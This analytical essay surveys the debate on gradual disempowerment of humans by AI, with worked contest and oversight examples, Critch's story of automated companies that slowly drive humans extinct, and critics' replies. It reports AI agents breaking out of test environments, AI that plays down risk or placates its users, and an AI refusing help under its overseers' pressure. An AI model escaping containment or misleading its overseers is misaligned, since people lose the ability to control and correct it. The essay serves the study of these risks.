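One participant in the debate over gradual disempowerment suggested testing collective direction by asking whether something would happen if all of humanity chose it. That test is demanding, and people already fail easier ones. For example, a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre, because the law also protects the company, and even a very large majority couldn't do it quickly. So collective direction is a matter of degree, and people had only some of it before AI.

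### A contest in which everyone keeps up

Suppose ten equally rich groups compete for a prize worth 100, such as the right to run a country's power stations. Each group spends what it likes on lobbying, and its chance of winning is its spending divided by everyone's spending, as in the contest function with m equal to 1. If nine groups spend 9 each and the tenth spends x, the tenth can expect to gain

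100 × x/(x + 81) − x

| Tenth group's spending | Its chance of winning | Its expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 |
| 18 | 18.2% | 0.2 |

The tenth group does best by spending 9 as well, so none of the ten has a reason to change. Each has a 10 per cent chance, the same as if they had drawn lots. But together they have used up 90 of the 100, so each can expect to gain 1 instead of 10. Copying keeps their chances equal but keeps the waste going, because a group that spent less would have a smaller chance than the others.

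The more groups compete, the more of the prize they waste on competing. Two groups would use up half of it, and a hundred, as in Christiano's example of 99 human groups and one AI, would use up 99 per cent. Cheaper lobbying wouldn't reduce the waste. If AI cut the price of a campaign to a tenth, each group would buy ten times as much campaigning and spend the same amount as before.

Taylor's unit-sum game can't show this loss. Its payoffs always add up to one, so no change can make every player better off. The ten groups' payoffs would each be a tenth whether the groups drew lots or spent 90 on lobbying.

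David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that if people's only income came from the government, he expects many would feel forced to become something like full-time activists, because they could only get ahead by persuading the government to give their group more. If every group campaigned equally well, their payments might stay the same despite all the campaigning.

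Some competition benefits customers, as when companies compete by improving their products. The losses are largest where groups mainly cancel out one another's efforts, as in lobbying, some advertising and arms races.

### Why Christiano expected little waste

Christiano expected little waste because he thought groups would eventually make the changes that benefit everyone. For the ten lobbying groups, an obvious change would be for all of them to cut their spending from 9 to 1. Their chances would stay the same, and each could expect to gain 9.

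The contest also shows how bargaining could fail, as he admitted it might. If nine groups keep to the limit of 1, the tenth does best by spending 21. That gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning and an expected gain of 49. The groups therefore need a way to check one another's spending and punish cheating, and a fine of 50 would be enough to deter it here.

Nine of the groups could impose the fine on the tenth, which is Christiano's remedy of stopping a minority instead of copying it. Unlike copying, this requires the groups to agree on a rule, share the burden of enforcing it and trust one another to follow it. When the strategy-stealing assumption depends on this remedy, it requires more coordination than equal shares provide.

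Christiano's third reason the assumption could fail is that people may be unable to build institutions that pursue their members' aims, even if they can build AI that does what it is told. Suppose a pension fund pays its managers according to its size. An AI that serves the managers faithfully might make the fund grow by discouraging members from withdrawing their money. The fund's share of wealth would rise, and so would its members' wealth on paper, but the members would have less say over how the money was used. Counting the fund and its members as one group would hide the members' loss of influence.

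### Companies that nobody steers

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story about where such institutions could lead. Companies adopt software that advises their managers, and then let it replace the managers, because companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, in what Critch calls a production web. They also sell people so many cheap goods that it is hard to prove in court that the companies do any harm. Their board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims differ from their own, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and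 oxygen, until humans die out.

Critch tells the story in three versions. In the first, managers lose their jobs before engineers, and in the second, engineers lose theirs first. In the third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All three versions end the same way, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

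Critch gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one friend. Critch likewise thinks that aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little unless people also reduce the pressure on all companies to compete.

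Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to companies that hand more control to AI, partly because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. They argue that governments, companies and individuals who resist the pressure to hand over control will eventually be displaced by those who don't.

A small example shows how this can happen while shares stay equal. Ten countries each have 100 units of wealth. A country that weakens its oversight of AI gains 5, but every country, including that one, loses 1 because of the added danger.

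| Countries that weaken oversight | Wealth of a strict country | Wealth of a lax country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | |
| One | 99 | 104 |
| Nine | 91 | 96 |
| All ten | | 95 |

Each country is 4 units richer if it weakens its oversight, whatever the others do, so all ten weaken it and each ends up with 95 units instead of 100. Each still has a tenth of the total. If one country had kept its oversight strict while the other nine weakened theirs, its share would have been only 9.5 per cent.

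### The reply that such AI would not be aligned

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the companies in Critch's story failed simply because their software didn't serve its users and owners. She accepted that AI systems aligned with different people could together produce a result that was worse for all of those people. But she thought people could ask their first aligned systems to design better ways of cooperating, and that uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if there was even a small chance that others would too.

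The story puzzled Christiano for a similar reason. He asked why an aligned AI running a company wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. He thought that if food and oxygen were running out, the AI should work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to secure electricity. He considered an AI misaligned if it kept people happy with each decision while taking them further from what they really wanted.

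Critch replied that the boards in his story had given up regular meetings with their AI because the meetings slowed their companies down. The AI might warn a board that it would serve the company's owners less well without the meetings, and the board would tell it to continue without them. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but they can't reach a deal. Critch conceded that he should have made it clearer that the story was about a failure to bargain.

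He also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks, because small departures from what people want can add up. If each step preserves 99.99 per cent of people's aims, only about 37 per cent remains after 10,000 steps. This calculation supports Critch if the errors accumulate, but an AI that noticed and corrected them could take any number of steps without the loss building up.

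Ryan Greenblatt, who expects self-interest to keep some people in power, made the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* that Kosoy and Christiano had made to Critch. One critic asked him to imagine two teams of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B tells its AI to do the same, but also to keep its humans in charge. The critic predicted that Team A would win and its humans would lose control.

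Greenblatt answered that if alignment was solved, Team B's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way and let its humans decide later how to use it. Keeping them alive and in charge would require almost no resources. If alignment wasn't solved, Team B would have to stop and work on it. In his example, each team is equally likely to be ahead, by anything up to three months. If Team B spends a month on alignment and has an even chance of succeeding, its chance of winning with its humans in control falls from a half to a sixth. Greenblatt attributed that loss to unsolved alignment, and didn't think *Gradual Disempowerment* had described it.

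He admitted that people could in theory all seek power and all end up with almost nothing, by doing so much damage to one another, but he hadn't seen a plausible account of how this would happen. So even the strongest defender of aligned AI in this debate agrees with Critch that the problem is possible. They disagree about how large the damage would be and how easily people could prevent it.

### Would a few people still be in charge?

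Some critics expect only a few people to keep control. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, thinks a frightening concentration of power is more likely than everyone losing power. He assumes that people can stop AI from telling serious lies or falsifying measurements, that nobody gives AI strong property rights before it is fully aligned, and that no global war seems worth fighting. Owners, politicians and consumers would then know roughly what their AI was doing, and could change it if the results were terrible.

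Roger asked when in the story shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to spend money on the starving. One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of the three conditions failed completely, and expected the condition about AI's rights to weaken first. Roger still asked for a concrete story, even a simplified one, in which each step was plausible and no dictator, shareholder or corrupt official ended up in charge.

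Tom Davidson reached a similar view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Only a few countries and companies would lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people would control them. These people would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and honest AI could warn them of coming problems. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then come out and take control of what the systems had gained.

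Carl Shulman had given Critch a similar answer. He argued that the United States, its allies and China produced a large part of the world's output, and had invaded small countries and regulated companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Because these powers were few and strong, they could make a deal and impose it on everyone else. He said this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the large powers before those powers acted. He also thought it possible, but unlikely, that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers.

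These arguments are persuasive about the people at the top, because a few dozen leaders can agree much more easily than eight billion people. But if the arguments are right, the leaders steer and everyone else has to hope that they steer well. Davidson acknowledges this, and says the economic forces described in *Gradual Disempowerment* point strongly towards wealth being concentrated among a few people.

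Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms adapting the AI for customers. The AI isn't fully aligned, but using it brings such large advantages that people find reasons to approve. They come to accept AI systems spending resources on their own projects, and they prefer AI that plays down the risk. Each person who goes along gains relative to other people, while humans as a whole lose to AI. This scenario requires many competitors, AI that is only partly aligned, and people who don't want to hear the truth. Davidson doubted that AI would stay partly aligned for long, because people would have millions of AI systems working on the problem.

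### AI that obeys unwise wishes

Steven Byrnes thought an AI could serve people and still let them end up miserable or dead when they could have changed course, because people want things that conflict. Someone may want to be safe in 20 years but also want to avoid a quarrel today. An AI that respects today's wishes is obeying that person, even if the result is a disaster. Byrnes was responding to Christiano, whose reply he read as implying that an AI that let this happen wasn't serving people.

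Byrnes gave the example of Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who could have consulted the world's best economists. Byrnes thinks they would all have told him that price controls would harm the country, but Chávez either didn't ask or didn't act on the answer. Byrnes saw no reason to expect a different result with AI advisers. He also mentioned American officials who kept people from getting tested for Covid-19 early in the pandemic. The officials were probably asking which procedure applied or how to avoid blame, and a faithful assistant would have helped them with that.

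Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". An AI that helps someone avoid the truth may be doing what its user intends, but it falls short of Christiano's standard, which counts the wishes people would have on reflection. The choice of definition affects whether people call the disaster a failure of alignment or a failure of wisdom, but the danger is the same either way.

Jan Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, shares Byrnes's worry. He thinks an AI that tries to work out what someone with conflicting wishes really wants could reach almost any answer, though he says today's systems sometimes give surprisingly sensible ones. He also doubts that leaders are as free to act on advice as Greenblatt assumes. Chief executives and prime ministers have their own preferences, but they also serve the needs of the organisation they lead, which rewards them with money and status.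 In his example, someone asks an AI about disempowerment, and the AI answers that the government needs massive reform. It then refuses to help, because government-aligned overseers monitor it and the advice could break the law.

### Does good advice to each group produce agreement?

The two sides differ most on whether groups that each get good advice will agree with one another. Christiano, Kosoy and Greenblatt expect well-advised people to see a bad outcome coming and avoid it. Good advice is enough for people who can protect themselves alone, as Greenblatt thinks shareholders can, but the ten countries have to act together. An honest adviser would correctly tell each country that it will be 4 units richer if it weakens its oversight, and that all ten should sign a treaty against doing so. Weakening oversight is much easier than agreeing on a treaty because it takes only one government.

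A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* said the open question is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race, or they might rush to make threats they couldn't take back. States with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would later cause them to lose power. In another reply, the paper's co-authors wrote that people may be fine if coordinating is easy, but if it is hard, they may lose their influence even though they see it coming.

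Whether the ten countries can keep a treaty depends largely on how soon they notice cheating. A country that cheats gains 4 units a year until the others find out. If they then abandon the treaty, it gets 5 units a year less than it would have under the treaty. If they catch it after one year, it loses what it gained within the next year. If it goes unnoticed for three years, it gains 12 units, and the others need almost two and a half years to cancel that out. If three years were enough to build a lead that nobody could reverse, the threat to abandon the treaty wouldn't deter it.

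AI could help with both detection and trust. One defender of cooperation pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese AI systems jointly design another AI, Consensus-1, mainly to enforce a treaty between the two countries. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* proposes a secure system that anyone may join and that gives members more resources if they cooperate. In the example of the ten countries, membership would have to be worth more than 4 units a year. People would still have to agree on either system and trust those who build it.

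Duvenaud agrees with Greenblatt and others that AI agents serving one person or organisation will at some stage naturally start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment for their own users' sake. He calls the problem perhaps a part or an extension of the alignment problem. This brings the two sides closer, but it leaves open whether agents working for different users will settle on the same solution.

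### What experiments show about AI and agreement

AI agents are already quite good at finding deals between two people, as in Anthropic's experimental market. But a sale needs only a willing buyer and a willing seller.

The design of the agents affects how often they agree. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, and ran more than 100,000 negotiations between them. Friendly agents reached deals more often, but when there was a deal, dominant agents took more of the value and friendly ones took less. Users who care mostly about their own share may therefore prefer agents that make agreement less likely.

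Problems that involve a whole group are closer to Critch's concern. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a game in which each player could keep 100 points or put them in a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Everyone does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its points. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, and its reasoning model o1 only 20 per cent. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

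This is a small warning that better reasoning by each player can make the group worse off. It doesn't show that capable AI can't cooperate, because players in the basic game couldn't negotiate or sign a binding deal. Both models are also old now.

AI has done better when researchers gave it the job of helping a group agree. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system to write statements that people with different political opinions could support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after using it. The participants were discussing public policy and didn't have to give anything up, so the study is better evidence about finding wording people can agree on than about keeping promises that require sacrifice. A fair test of the dispute would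 give each side its own AI, a real incentive to cheat and the chance to make binding agreements, then measure whether better AI led to better results for the whole group.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

AI companies faced such a temptation in 2026. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first, the only one a company can do alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match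 the commitment, and that Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's view.

The companies kept competing. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

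This looks much like Critch's boards, who each want the others to slow down. We would also see this if the calls were partly public relations, or an attempt to hold back rivals. Companies did sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke out of their test environments, and it shelved a model planned for October after internal safety tests. A company has its own reasons to fix a model it can't control, but it can't slow the rest of the industry by itself.

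The episode is useful evidence because Amodei and Altman had already described the problem in public, so they didn't need an AI to point it out. They lacked an agreement, and better AI might still help them reach one by making it easier to check what competitors are doing.

### When shares change but people still steer

People can also steer an outcome together even if some groups lose share. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China's share of world output has since grown several times over, and the shares of many of the original signatories have fallen. Countries have still stopped producing almost all of the chemicals the treaty covers, as those signatories chose in 1987.

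Votes can also give people influence over the outcome that doesn't depend on their wealth. The group that owns 5 per cent of capital but makes up half the population could lose most of its income and still have half the votes. If governments followed election results, the group could help decide how fast companies automate or what land to protect. This requires political power to stay independent of wealth, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

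People might even gain control over the outcome by making fewer decisions themselves. Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI doesn't always mean losing control, since aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than human officials. City residents who want less traffic may get closer to that goal by letting a good system run the traffic lights than by voting on each one. They still steer if they can change the goal, see whether the system is meeting it and switch it off.

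Agreements made early can hold for a long time, but only with the cooperation of parties that have since gained share. China had its own reasons to protect the ozone layer. If a treaty instead limited something the fastest-growing country badly wanted to do, the other signatories would have to penalize it heavily for leaving, which gets harder as their share of the world economy falls.
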